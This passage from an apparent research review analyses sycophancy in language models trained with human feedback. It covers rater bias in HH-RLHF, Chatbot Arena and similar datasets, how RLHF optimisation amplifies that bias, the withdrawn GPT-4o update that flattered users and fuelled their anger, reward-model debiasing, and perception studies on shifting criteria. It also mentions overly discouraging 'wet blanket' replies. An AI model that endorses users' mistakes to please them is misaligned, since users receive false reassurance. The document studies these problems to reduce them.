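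The estimates are rough. Random grading errors would pull both rates towards 50%, making d' and w look smaller than they are. Raters were choosing the more helpful or more likeable response, so even where d' is near zero, they may have noticed errors without acting on them. The bonus includes anything that tends to come with agreement, such as a warmer tone. In Chatbot Arena, the two responses usually came from different models. If weaker models wrongly objected more often, users may have rejected those responses for other faults, which would inflate both H and w.

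### Who rated, and under what instructions

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the raters' roles help explain the differences between the datasets. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions and can pick whichever they like. The HH-RLHF workers acted as users and chose the more helpful response. The Community Alignment annotators took part in a study of diverse values, which may have made them more attentive to the merits of each view.

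Differences in language, topic and tie rate explain Community Alignment's weaker lean less well. The dataset's gap was just 0.7 points even in English-only comparisons. It contains more moral and personal topics than HH-RLHF, but the contrast with Chatbot Arena remains when we compare only invalid moral claims. Its responses tied more often, which left less room for a preference to show, but the lean was also weaker among untied pairs.

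The average for Community Alignment masks opposite leans. Among annotators in the United States, the gap was +10.1 points for invalid factual claims and −14.2 for contested claims about the user's own character or abilities. Under this protocol, these annotators still favoured agreement on some subjects and penalised it on others.

Two patterns suggest that having a personal stake matters. First, as the potential harm from a wrong answer rose from low to high, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Real users may want reassurance about a serious problem, whereas workers playing a user don't have the problem. Second, when Chatbot Arena users made claims that nobody else could verify, the gap was 17.2 points if they seemed to want validation and 5.3 if they invited criticism. In HH-RLHF, the corresponding gaps were 5.6 and 8.4. These comparisons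 are between different conversations, so they cannot show that a wish caused the difference, but whether users seemed to want validation is the closest thing to a measure of a wish in any of these analyses.

Working conditions may matter too. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that raters under time pressure may rely on superficial features, and that forcing raters to choose can hide their uncertainty. Time pressure could increase the reward for a confident, agreeable tone, while arbitrary forced choices would pull the results towards 50%. To separate the effect of the raters from that of the instructions, a study would need to give the same pairs to both kinds of rater under both sets of instructions.

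### Warmth and flawed premises

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for social sycophancy, their term for excessive protection of the user's self-image. They compared the preferred and rejected responses to 1,445 requests for advice from LMSys, UltraFeedback and PRISM, and those in 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. GPT-4o checked each response for validation of the user's feelings or perspective, indirectness in place of clear guidance, and acceptance of the user's framing of the problem.

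| Feature | Advice: preferred | Advice: rejected | HH-RLHF: preferred | HH-RLHF: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Indirectness | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Acceptance of framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

Preferred responses contained significantly more validation and indirectness, but they accepted the user's framing no more often. Of these three behaviors, accepting a flawed premise is the closest to endorsing a mistake, so if raters wanted their premises confirmed, preferred responses should have accepted the user's framing more often. Cheng and colleagues did not separate flawed premises from sound ones, and they may have found no difference because raters rewarded responses for accepting some premises and penalized them for accepting others.

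The other two features could reflect raters' liking for tact. *FIGS* (2026), which presents a rival test of sycophancy, objects that the ELEPHANT scorers count warmth as sycophancy. Replies written to score as low as possible on all three features passed the ELEPHANT test, but most failed the rival test's standard for appropriate validation. The preference results are therefore better evidence that raters like considerate replies than that they like false ones.

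These findings are also less independent than the number of datasets suggests, because Sharma et al., Bhattacharjee et al. and Cheng et al. all used HH-RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) notes that UltraFeedback's judgements come from AI, so they don't measure what human raters want.

### A dataset that records raters' values

PRISM comes closest to recording what each rater believes. *PRISM-X* (2026) describes how 1,500 participants in 75 countries first wrote a description of their values and a short "constitution" for how an AI should behave. They then wrote their own prompts and rated responses from up to four models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers stored these ratings as scores from 1 to 100, which participants did not see.

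A researcher could use these records to test whether people give higher ratings to responses that share their values. This would test the influence of the rater's own view better than any analysis of HH-RLHF, where that view is unknown. But a general statement of values does not show what the person thinks about a particular claim, let alone whether they want it to be true. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) also explains that the project sought controversial and value-laden prompts, and many of these have no agreed correct answer.

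### Why choices alone are not enough

Without knowing which answers are correct, a researcher cannot separate raters' sensitivity to correctness from their bonus for pleasing answers. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, raters chose the agreeing response in 59% of pairs where the two responses differed. Raters with a d' of 1 and no bonus would produce this figure if the agreeing response was correct in 67% of the pairs. Raters with the same d' and a bonus of 0.4 would also produce it if the agreeing response was correct in half of them.

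Collecting more choices would only make the 59% figure more precise, so researchers need an answer key. The estimates from the flags for wrong agreement and wrong objection used a language model's judgements as the key, so their accuracy is limited by the accuracy of those judgements.

Even with a perfect answer key, researchers could not find the criterion, c, from raters' choices between answers, because a rater who became equally stricter about every answer would still make the same choices. They would also have to ask raters whether each answer is acceptable on its own.

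### Sycophancy without a human rater's wish

Bhattacharjee and colleagues show with AI judges that a sycophantic model is not in itself evidence of biased raters. They searched 3,602 values for 20 that would lead a judge to favour sycophancy, and had Claude Opus write grading instructions for each of the 20. The request did not mention sycophancy, but the instructions for "social harmony" rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they also wrote instructions that favoured its opposite.

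They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, separately under each set of instructions. After 1,000 steps, models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposites. The difference grew steadily from 0.3 points at step 10 and was positive for all 20 values. Another 20 values, chosen at random, had effects in both directions. The experiment shows that the wording of instructions can make a model more inclined to agree, but not how often developers' own instructions do so.

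Sycophancy can also increase after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a paragraph describing the user directly before a message containing a doubtful claim. Inappropriate agreement rose by 7.0 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else made little difference. When a long, unrelated conversation about science and mathematics followed the description of the user, the increase over the baseline shrank to 2.4 points.

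The text that models learn from before preference training also matters. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) identified an internal pattern associated with sycophancy in three open models and measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. In two of the models, preference data activated it about as much on average as the example responses used in instruction training, which comes earlier. In all three, the four datasets that activated it most came from instruction training. These results measure how sycophantic the text is, not which responses raters chose, so they do not contradict the estimated bonus, but they suggest that a bonus in the labels may explain only part of a model's sycophantic behaviour.

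### The seven predictions

| Prediction | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The effect appears in mixed pairs | Supported | The estimated bonus is positive in all three datasets, though a liking for tact could produce it |
| Pleasing wrong answers win more often as questions get harder | Supported | The misconception experiment found this, but every rival account predicts it |
| The effect is stronger when the rater shares the user's belief | Untested | The datasets do not record what raters believed about each claim |
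| Agreement has an advantage on both sides of a dispute | Untested | No analysis matched opposite sides of the same dispute |
| Unwelcome corrections lose more than half the time | Supported in two datasets, contradicted in one | They lost 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment |
| Voting makes errors more common once the bonus exceeds the quality gap | Untested | The mixed pairs in the large datasets have not been relabelled by several raters each |
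| Overall accuracy hardly moves | Untested | This needs an independent answer key and a comparison with neutral material |

Cheng and colleagues compiled 1,591 personal conflicts, each told once by the person in the right and once by the person in the wrong. On average, the models they tested told both parties that they were not at fault in 48% of the conflicts. Researchers could use the same conflicts to test people, by showing them responses to both versions and seeing whether those people favour agreement with whoever is asking, or only with the side they sympathise with.

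The prediction about voting would be cheap to test. Sharma and colleagues suggest combining more people's preferences to improve reward models. This is sound advice where most raters choose the correction, as they usually did for the misconceptions. But in 58% of the mixed pairs from HH-RLHF, the rater chose the response that wrongly agreed. If the chance of that choice were 58% for every mixed pair and raters judged independently, a majority of five would choose the wrong response 65% of the time. Asking five new raters to judge each of a few hundred such pairs would show whether voting helps or makes the problem worse.

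## How does training turn a lean in the labels into a sycophantic model?

In an estimated 58% of the mixed pairs from HH-RLHF, raters chose the response that wrongly agreed with the user. A model trained on such labels could wrongly agree much less often than that, or almost always, depending on how often it agreed before and how hard training pushes it towards higher rewards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia, works out the relationship.

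### Training as reweighting

The training objective rewards high scores and penalises drift from the starting model π₀, with β as the weight of the penalty. If the model could adopt any mixture of answers, the best mixture would be

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp[k × r(x, y)] / Z

where k = 1/β is the strength of optimisation, and Z is the average of exp[k × r] over the starting model's answers. In this idealised picture, training adds no new answers. It makes highly rewarded answers more common and the rest rarer.

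Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's mistaken view and 0 if it corrects it. Training then changes the rate of agreement by

Cov(A, exp[k × r]) / Z

where the covariance is over the starting model's answers. Agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have a higher average weight, exp[k × r], than corrections. If p is the share of answers that agreed before training, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers, the new share is

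p × m₁ / [p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀].

When optimisation is weak, the mean reward gap alone determines whether the model becomes more or less sycophantic. This gap is the average reward for agreeing answers minus the average reward for corrections.

### A model with two kinds of answer

In the simplest case, every agreeing answer has one reward and every correction has another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between them is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters choose agreement, and training multiplies the model's odds of agreeing by exp(k × gap). Suppose the starting model agrees with mistaken users 20% of the time:

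| Strength (k) | Raters choose agreement 36% of the time (gap −0.57) | 58% of the time (gap 0.32) | 65% of the time (gap 0.61) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 12% | 26% | 32% |
| 2 | 7% | 32% | 46% |
| 5 | 1% | 55% | 84% |
| 10 | Under 1% | 86% | 99% |

The 36% column represents raters with a d' of 1 who give the pleasing answer a bonus of 0.5. They choose the wrong answer more than a third of the time, yet training on their labels makes the model less sycophantic. Agreement increases only if raters choose the wrong answer more than half the time, which happens in Thurstone's model when the bonus exceeds d'.

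The 58% column uses the estimate for HH-RLHF. A small majority of the labels favours agreement, but strong optimisation produces a model that agrees 86% of the time. The 65% column shows that the model becomes sycophantic sooner when each of those labels is replaced with the majority choice of five independent raters.

The result also depends on how often the starting model agrees with mistaken users. If it did so only 0.1% of the time, a gap of 0.32 would raise the rate to just 2% at a strength of 10. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is largely protected, but at a strength of 20 the rate would still reach 38%.

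Real rewards vary within each kind of answer, and strong optimisation favours the answers with the highest rewards. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 99% of corrections have a reward of 0 and the other 1%, which are unusually well explained, have a reward of 3. Agreement rises from 20% to 36% at an optimisation strength of 1, then falls to 6% at a strength of 3 as the well-explained corrections become more common. A few flattering answers with very high rewards could instead increase agreement.

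### Why a majority for agreement is not enough

To connect the mean reward gap to the labels, Shapira and colleagues define a mixed-pair bias statistic. For each pair with one agreeing answer and one correction, they take the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer, convert it to log odds, and average over all the pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, this average equals the mean reward gap.

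Raters can choose agreement in most mixed pairs even when the average log odds are negative. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers are plausible, and raters prefer them to any correction 60% of the time. The other 10% are blatantly false, and raters prefer them only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement 54% of the time. The plausible answers have log odds of 0.41 and the blatantly false ones −4.60, so the average is −0.09. Very weak optimisation would therefore make the model slightly less sycophantic.

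This exception offers little reassurance, because agreement in the same example rises from 20% to 25% at an optimisation strength of 1 and to 63% at a strength of 5. The model stops giving blatantly false answers and gives plausible ones more often. The mean reward gap is therefore a poor predictor of the model's behaviour under strong optimisation.

The Bradley–Terry model may also fit the raters' choices badly, though Shapira and colleagues prove a limit on how much this matters. If all the relevant probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, for example, an average error of three percentage points could cancel a bias statistic as large as 0.33. The estimate for HH-RLHF is 0.32, and it pools many different prompts as though raters leaned equally on all of them. It illustrates the mechanism but is not enough to predict how a model trained on that dataset would behave.

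### Measuring the gap in reward models

Shapira and colleagues looked for such gaps in three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons. Their prompts were mostly factual questions. In some, the user suggested an answer, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise. In others, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 responses that supported the user and 64 that corrected the user.

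Agreement received a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. That share was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size. It was slightly higher when the user challenged an answer than when they suggested one.

So correction received a higher reward on most prompts. Optimisation should reduce sycophancy on those prompts and increase it on the others. This may help explain why Sharma and colleagues found that stronger optimisation increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

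The 30% to 40% figure has two weaknesses. The instructions changed the style of the responses as well as their content, and the researchers did not control for length or warmth, so the reward models may have given higher scores to an encouraging tone. Some prompts may also have contained no mistake, since one published example asks for the model's favourite colour and one template has the user suggest the correct answer.

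The researchers then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They divided the prompts by whether the reward favoured agreement or correction, used another model to generate N ordinary responses to each, and selected the one the reward model scored highest. This method, called best-of-N sampling, depends only on how the responses rank. A response that outranks a share U of the model's answers beats N − 1 random competitors with probability U^(N−1), so a larger N increasingly favours the top-ranked responses.

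As N increased, the selected responses became more sycophantic where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. The researchers used the same reward model to measure the gap and to select responses, so some match was likely. But they measured the gap on responses that other models wrote to specification, and it still predicted the direction of change for ordinary responses.

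In one comparison, a model trained by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the version it started from. The comparison covers only one pair of models and does not isolate the effect of the raters' lean.

### Raters who wrote the prompt

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the lean is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, because that rater is the most likely to share the mistaken belief. Suppose that raters have a d' of 1, and that those who share the user's mistaken belief give agreement a bonus of 1. If all the raters who wrote the prompts shared the belief, they would choose the agreeing response 50% of the time. If only 30% of independent raters shared it, they would choose that response 32% of the time. The reward gap would be zero with the prompt writers and −0.76 with the independent raters, so optimisation would reduce sycophancy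 only with the independent raters.

Nobody appears to have tested the conjecture directly, and existing datasets are poorly suited to testing it. Raters in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena judged conversations they had taken part in, so neither dataset provides an independent group. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment on misconceptions, the raters had not written the prompts and usually preferred corrections, which is consistent with the conjecture, but there was no comparison group of prompt writers.

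Researchers could run a test in which people write prompts about things they believe, then judge responses both to their own prompts and to other people's. If the true rates were 50% and 32%, about 120 mixed pairs of each kind would be enough to detect the difference, provided the judgements were independent.

### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-known case of sycophancy linked to user feedback. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was behaving badly. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

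OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, which cover matters such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. Adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the mix could weaken the main signal's restraint on sycophancy, as OpenAI believes the update's combined changes did. Changing the weights can switch the combined reward from favouring corrections to favouring agreement, even when neither signal has changed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal gives corrections an advantage of 0.5 and the clicks give agreement an advantage of 1. If the clicks have 20% of the total weight, corrections keep an advantage of 0.2. If they have 40%, agreement has an advantage of 0.1, and further optimisation makes the model more sycophantic.

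User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the company went ahead because users in a small trial liked it. If users approve of agreement, a trial that measures approval will not reveal sycophancy. OpenAI has since said it would add tests for sycophancy and allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release even when trial results look good.

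OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would help if people come to regret having been flattered, but otherwise it may not, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments said they were more likely to return to the version that agreed with them.

### A penalty for agreement

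Developers can try to correct the reward after raters have finished their work. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty that developers would subtract from the reward whenever a response endorses a mistaken view:

corrected reward = r − λ, where λ = ln(m₁/m₀) / k

If corrections already have the higher average weight, λ is zero. In the example with two kinds of answer and a gap of 0.32, λ is also 0.32, and agreement stays at 20% however strong the optimisation is. This method stays closer to the model that ordinary training would produce than any other way of preventing an increase, but it does not remove sycophancy that the starting model already had.

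The researchers did not train a model with this penalty. To use it, a developer would have to know which prompts contain a mistake, because a penalty on all agreement would also penalise agreement with users who are right. The developer would also need a reliable way to detect agreement. Even a good detector makes errors, and optimisation may teach the model to exploit them, for instance by hinting at agreement without stating it.

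Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, tested a similar penalty. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to score sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity, and subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward. They then had a language model give feedback on 300 poems that the user claimed to like, claimed to dislike or said nothing about, and measured how much the user's stated opinion changed the feedback.

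The experiment used best-of-N sampling with up to 32 responses. As N increased, the user's opinion had more influence with the ordinary reward and less with the penalty. This is good evidence that a penalty can make feedback less dependent on what the user wants to hear. But a poem has no correct rating, so the experiment does not show whether the model would still agree with users who were right.

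### Removing agreement from the reward model

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested that on four recent reward models and an older one, DeBERTa. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the reward model could otherwise answer correctly, it preferred the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time.

To correct this, they took the difference between the reward model's average internal activity for responses that accepted a user's suggestion and its average for responses that gave another answer. They removed the part of each response's activity that lay along the direction of this difference, then calculated the reward from what was left.

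The table averages their results over four sets of questions. The "wrong suggestion" column covers questions that the reward model answered correctly without help, and the "right suggestion" column covers those it got wrong.

| Reward model | Accepted a wrong suggestion | Accepted a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67% → 64% | 44% → 29% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 46% → 35% | 47% → 26% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 26% → 18% | 44% → 26% |
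| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52% → 50% | 82% → 28% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29% → 24% | 39% → 27% |

Acceptance of wrong suggestions fell significantly in 12 of the 20 combinations of reward model and question set, and rose in one. But acceptance of right suggestions fell significantly in 17 and rose in two. On average, the acceptance rate fell from 44% to 38% for wrong suggestions and from 51% to 27% for right ones.

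If a right suggestion counts as the signal, removing the direction made the reward models' criterion for agreeing with users stricter. Hits (agreeing with a right suggestion) fell more than false alarms (agreeing with a wrong one), so sensitivity also dropped, by roughly 0.5. This is unsurprising because the method for finding the direction contrasted agreement with disagreement, whether or not the user was right, so removing that direction discouraged agreement in general.

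The same method worked much better on a simpler bias. Before the correction, phrasing a correct answer with uncertainty lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Afterwards, it made almost no difference on average. Fein and colleagues conclude that the reward models' preference for agreement is too entangled with useful information to remove with this method.

### Giving suspect labels less weight

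A developer can also intervene one step earlier and have the reward model learn less from comparisons that look biased. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) uses a language model to estimate the probability D that a rater's choice reflects a bias. The comparison then gets the weight

1 / (1 + exp[−s × (θ − D)])

where θ is the probability at which the weight is one half, and s determines how sharply the weight falls around that point. The estimate concerns the response the rater chose. A rater who resists a tempting mistake therefore keeps nearly full influence.

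The researchers simulated raters who made reasoning errors such as anchoring, or giving too much weight to early information. In the main test, three-quarters of the labels favoured the biased answer. The language model chose the correct answer 42% of the time before training and about 2% after ordinary training on these labels. With the weights, it chose correctly 68% of the time. When the labels were evenly split, ordinary training left accuracy at 48%, so the fall to 2% shows how training can amplify a majority error.

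How well the method works depends on whether the judge model recognises the bias. For the 21 kinds of error that it identified with more than 85% accuracy, the weights improved results by over 80 percentage points. For the four it identified less than 55% of the time, the improvement was at most one point.

A wish for a pleasing answer may be harder to recognise than anchoring, because the judge would have to know whether the user's claim was true, and a rater may choose an agreeing response for good reasons. If a judge could identify the affected pairs, the adjustment would be modest. When raters choose wrong agreement 58% of the time, giving those choices 72% of the weight of the corrections would reduce the reward gap to zero, since 0.58 × 0.72 ≈ 0.42, the share of choices that favour the correction. Applying the same discount when the user was right would teach the model to withhold deserved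 agreement.

Other corrections use human choices as the standard. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) estimates how AI labels differ from a smaller set of human labels and subtracts the effect of that difference from the training objective. If human raters favour agreement and the AI judge does not, this method would put the human bias back into the training objective.

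### Sycophancy in recent models

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, but also reports a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A model that had become stricter about agreeing, without getting better at recognising when the user is right, could show both changes. To distinguish this from better judgement, a test has to include users who are right as well as users who are wrong.

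The statement compares two of Anthropic's own models, so it does not show how they compare with OpenAI's or Google's. Comparing finished models also cannot show which part of training made the difference. OpenAI's 2025 plans illustrate the difficulty, because they combined changes to training, the model's standing instructions and the tests before release.

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found that how sycophantic a model is depends on how people access it. A sycophancy score from one access mode may therefore misrepresent what people experience in another.

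Grading adds further error. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of the sycophancy benchmark SycEval, four people labelled 48 responses that a language model had also graded. The annotators barely agreed on how to classify the ten responses that the generation limit had cut off. On the complete responses, the grader agreed with the majority of annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. But when it differed from the majority, it almost always marked as incorrect an answer that they considered correct. A grader with this tendency could record that a model gave in to a user's challenge when the model had only repeated its correct answer in different words.

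## Which debiasing procedures have worked in perception experiments, and can they be used on raters?

To correct for a rater's wish, a procedure has to bring the criteria for pleasing and unwelcome answers closer together without lowering sensitivity. Making the rater stricter about all answers by the same amount leaves the gap unchanged. Suppose a rater with a d' of 1 has a criterion of −0.5 for pleasing answers and 0.5 for unwelcome ones, and a training course raises both by 0.5. The rater now accepts 31% of pleasing incorrect answers instead of 50%, but rejects 69% of unwelcome correct ones instead of 50%. The criteria are still 1.0 apart, so the pleasing answer has the same advantage as before in a pairwise comparison.

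Psychologists have tested many ways of moving a criterion, mostly to correct biases that come from expectations. Much of the evidence comes from studies of visual search for rare targets, such as weapons in luggage or tumours in X-rays. Nobody appears to have tested these procedures on raters who had a randomly assigned reason to want an AI answer to be correct.

| Procedure | Source of the bias | Effect on c | Effect on d' |
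|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback after every item | Expectation | Larger shift towards the common answer | No reliable change |
| Pay for accuracy | Existing views about news | No change | Higher |
| Extra targets mixed into the work | Expectation | More targets reported in one study, no change in another | Higher in one study |
| Forced choice | Expectation | Bias disappears, then returns with a yes-or-no question | Not separated |
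| Showing people where they have looked | Expectation | No benefit | No benefit |
| Neutral line-up instructions | Expectation and pressure to choose | Stricter | Not separated |
| Considering the opposite | Existing beliefs and wishes | Not measured | Not measured |
| Warnings about bias | Existing views about news | No change | No change |
| Misinformation training | Existing views about news | Stricter or unchanged | Disputed |

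### Feedback after every judgement

People miss far more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an early experiment in which misses rose from 7% to 30% as the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was stricter by 1.80 standard deviations (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity changed by 0.13, with an interval that included zero. The criterion shift may be somewhat exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects.

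When a rater checks a good AI model's answers, errors are the rare targets. A rater who seldom sees an error will therefore tend to accept the next answer that contains one.

Telling people after every image whether they were right made the shift larger, by about 0.97 standard deviations. Caruso and colleagues explain that most of this feedback confirms that no target was present, which strengthens the expectation that the next image has none. Summaries after each block of images had no reliable effect, although all six estimates came from a single publication. In two applied tasks, spotting road hazards and identifying cancerous blood cells, people became stricter about reporting rare targets only when they received feedback.

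Misleading feedback can push the criterion the other way. In one experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, the researchers told participants that some of their correct "no target" responses had been misses, and the participants began to report more targets. In a simulated mammography task, exaggerated reports of misses made people too ready to report cancer. So feedback moves the criterion towards whichever answer it makes look common, and it can be used against mistaken expectations. If a rater assumes that agreeable answers are usually right, feedback on a set in which half of them are wrong could correct that assumption, but the rater would still have as much reason to want them to be right.

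### Paying for accuracy

Paying people for correct verdicts has a better record of improving sensitivity. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* pooled participant-level data from 30 experiments in which 30,530 people judged news. Financial incentives improved discrimination between true and false items but did not shift the criterion. Feedback and reminders to think about accuracy had no significant effect on either.

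An unchanged criterion is disappointing if the aim is to remove a bias, though it is good news if people had none to begin with. In the betting and factory experiments, participants earned rewards for correct answers and still leaned towards the answer they hoped for. Sultan and colleagues also paid for each correct judgement of a headline, and congenial headlines still had an advantage. Paying raters for accuracy should therefore improve a developer's labels overall but leave some of the bias in place.

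A developer could instead counteract the wish with unequal payments. For a rater with a d' of 1 and a criterion of −0.5 on pleasing answers, the payment for correctly rejecting a pleasing answer would be about 1.65 times the payment for correctly accepting one, according to the formula for the best cut-off (ln 1.65 = 0.5). *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets in visual search faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal, although rarity had a stronger effect than reward. But this scheme works only if the developer knows which answers please which rater, and if raters respond to payoffs to a similar degree, which they don't.

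### How stable a person's criterion shifts are

In *Who Gives a Criterion Shift?*, Layher, Dixit and Miller measured how far the same people moved their criterion on ten days over six weeks. In each block of the first experiment, 39 participants saw 100 faces for 0.3 seconds each and then judged 200 faces as old or new. They earned 5 cents for every correct answer. In strict blocks a false alarm cost them 10 cents and a miss cost nothing, while in lenient blocks the penalties were reversed. In a second experiment, another 39 people received a fixed payment, and 25% of the faces were old in strict blocks and 75% in lenient ones.

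Some people moved their criterion a long way in every session, and others hardly moved it. The median correlation between shifts in one session and the next was 0.75 with payoffs and 0.83 with base rates. In a later experiment with pictures of scenes, people's shifts were consistent between a memory task and a visual detection task. Differences in personality, motivation or performance on other cognitive tasks did not explain how far people shifted.

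The penalties and the base rates both justified the same cut-offs, a likelihood ratio of 3 in strict blocks and 1/3 in lenient ones. We can therefore work out the ideal gap between the two criteria, which is 2 × ln 3 divided by d', and compare it with the average gap in each condition:

| What varied | Times each face appeared | d' | Observed gap | Ideal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | 1 | 0.41 | 2.03 | 5.4 |
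| Penalties | 5 | 0.87 | 1.98 | 2.5 |
| Base rates | 1 | 0.27 | 1.20 | 8.1 |
| Base rates | 5 | 0.85 | 1.35 | 2.6 |

The ideal gap more than doubles when memory is poor, but the observed gap hardly changed. People seem to shift by a habitual amount, whether the task is easy or hard. If raters do the same, a payment scheme based on the formula would overcorrect some of them and barely affect others.

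A person's criterion in neutral blocks also did not predict how far they shifted it, so a developer has to measure each rater's lean towards pleasing answers directly and cannot infer it from general leniency. The high correlations suggest that such a measurement would stay useful for weeks. But these participants were following explicit instructions about penalties and base rates, and it is unknown whether a shift caused by a wish is equally stable.

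Layher and colleagues also found that people who shifted their cut-off too little still set strict standards for reporting high confidence. They infer that these people can use a stricter cut-off but are unwilling to. A developer could therefore ask raters how confident they are that an answer is correct and choose the cut-off afterwards, instead of trying to persuade each rater to adopt a stricter one.

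### Mixing in known targets

Many countries require baggage screeners to use software that projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and tells them when they have found one. Developers similarly hide questions with known answers among a rater's tasks. Both practices are mainly meant to monitor performance, but they may also change it.

Researchers led by Jeremy Wolfe tried seven ways of improving the detection of rare targets, including slower responses and working in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback. This raised both hits and false alarms, as a shift in the criterion would.

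Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, compared such a burst with the same number of extra trials scattered through the work. Their 102 participants searched for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. Adding 50 trials with feedback raised the hit rate on the original displays about equally in both arrangements. False alarms stayed below 2.2% and did not increase, so the researchers attribute the gain to sensitivity. A small shift in the criterion is hard to detect at such low rates, because lowering it by 0.2 would raise false alarms only from 1.1% to 1.8%. But participants also took longer to decide that no T was present (2.99 seconds instead of 2.76), and a later experiment with eye tracking found no change in the criterion.

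In that later work, the extra trials helped people find targets similar to those in the trials, but helped much less with other targets. By analogy, a developer who adds arithmetic errors to a rater's work might not help the rater notice an invented quotation. Becker and colleagues also conclude that the extra trials worked by making targets seem more common, which is again a change in expectation rather than desire.

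The benefit is less certain outside the laboratory. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials, images with a known cancer, did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* offers a rival explanation of why people miss rare targets, attributing much of the effect to lapses of attention. If that is right, known targets may help partly by keeping people alert, which might benefit a bored rater whether or not the answers were pleasing.

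### Forced choice and controlled looking

Becker and colleagues describe an experiment that eliminated the problem of rare targets. The researchers asked participants which item looked most like a target, instead of whether a target was present. When there was a target, participants often picked it. A baggage screener can't work this way, because somebody has to decide whether to open the bag. Other researchers therefore added a second step, in which participants said whether the item they had picked was a target, and the bias came back in that step.

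The same thing could happen with AI answers. Asking which of two answers is better removes the effect of a rater's general reluctance to say "yes" or "no", but the rater's criterion matters again if the developer then asks whether the winner is correct. Unlike an expectation that targets are rare, a wish for one particular answer also biases the comparison, in favor of that answer.

People may look mainly at the evidence for the answer they want, so another approach is to control what they look at. Wolf and colleagues' gaze experiments suggest that this can change what people see in an ambiguous picture. Showing people what they have missed does not seem to be enough. Peltier and Becker (2017), *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, used eye tracking to mark the areas a participant had already searched, but this did not improve performance. In other studies, making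 people wait before responding also failed, as did showing half of the display at a time. For written answers, a stronger control would be to require raters to judge each factual claim separately, so that they cannot skim past the doubtful ones. This might reduce selective checking, but raters could still judge each claim as leniently as usual.

### Hiding the welcome answer

Forensic science instead tries to keep the examiner from knowing which answer is welcome. In 2006 the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues gave five fingerprint examiners pairs of prints that the examiners themselves had judged to match years earlier. The researchers told them that the prints came from a notorious case of mistaken identification, and four of the five changed their verdict. The story changed what the examiners expected but gave them no personal stake in the answer. Because they had previously called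 every pair a match, the experiment also cannot separate a change in sensitivity (d') from a change in threshold (c).

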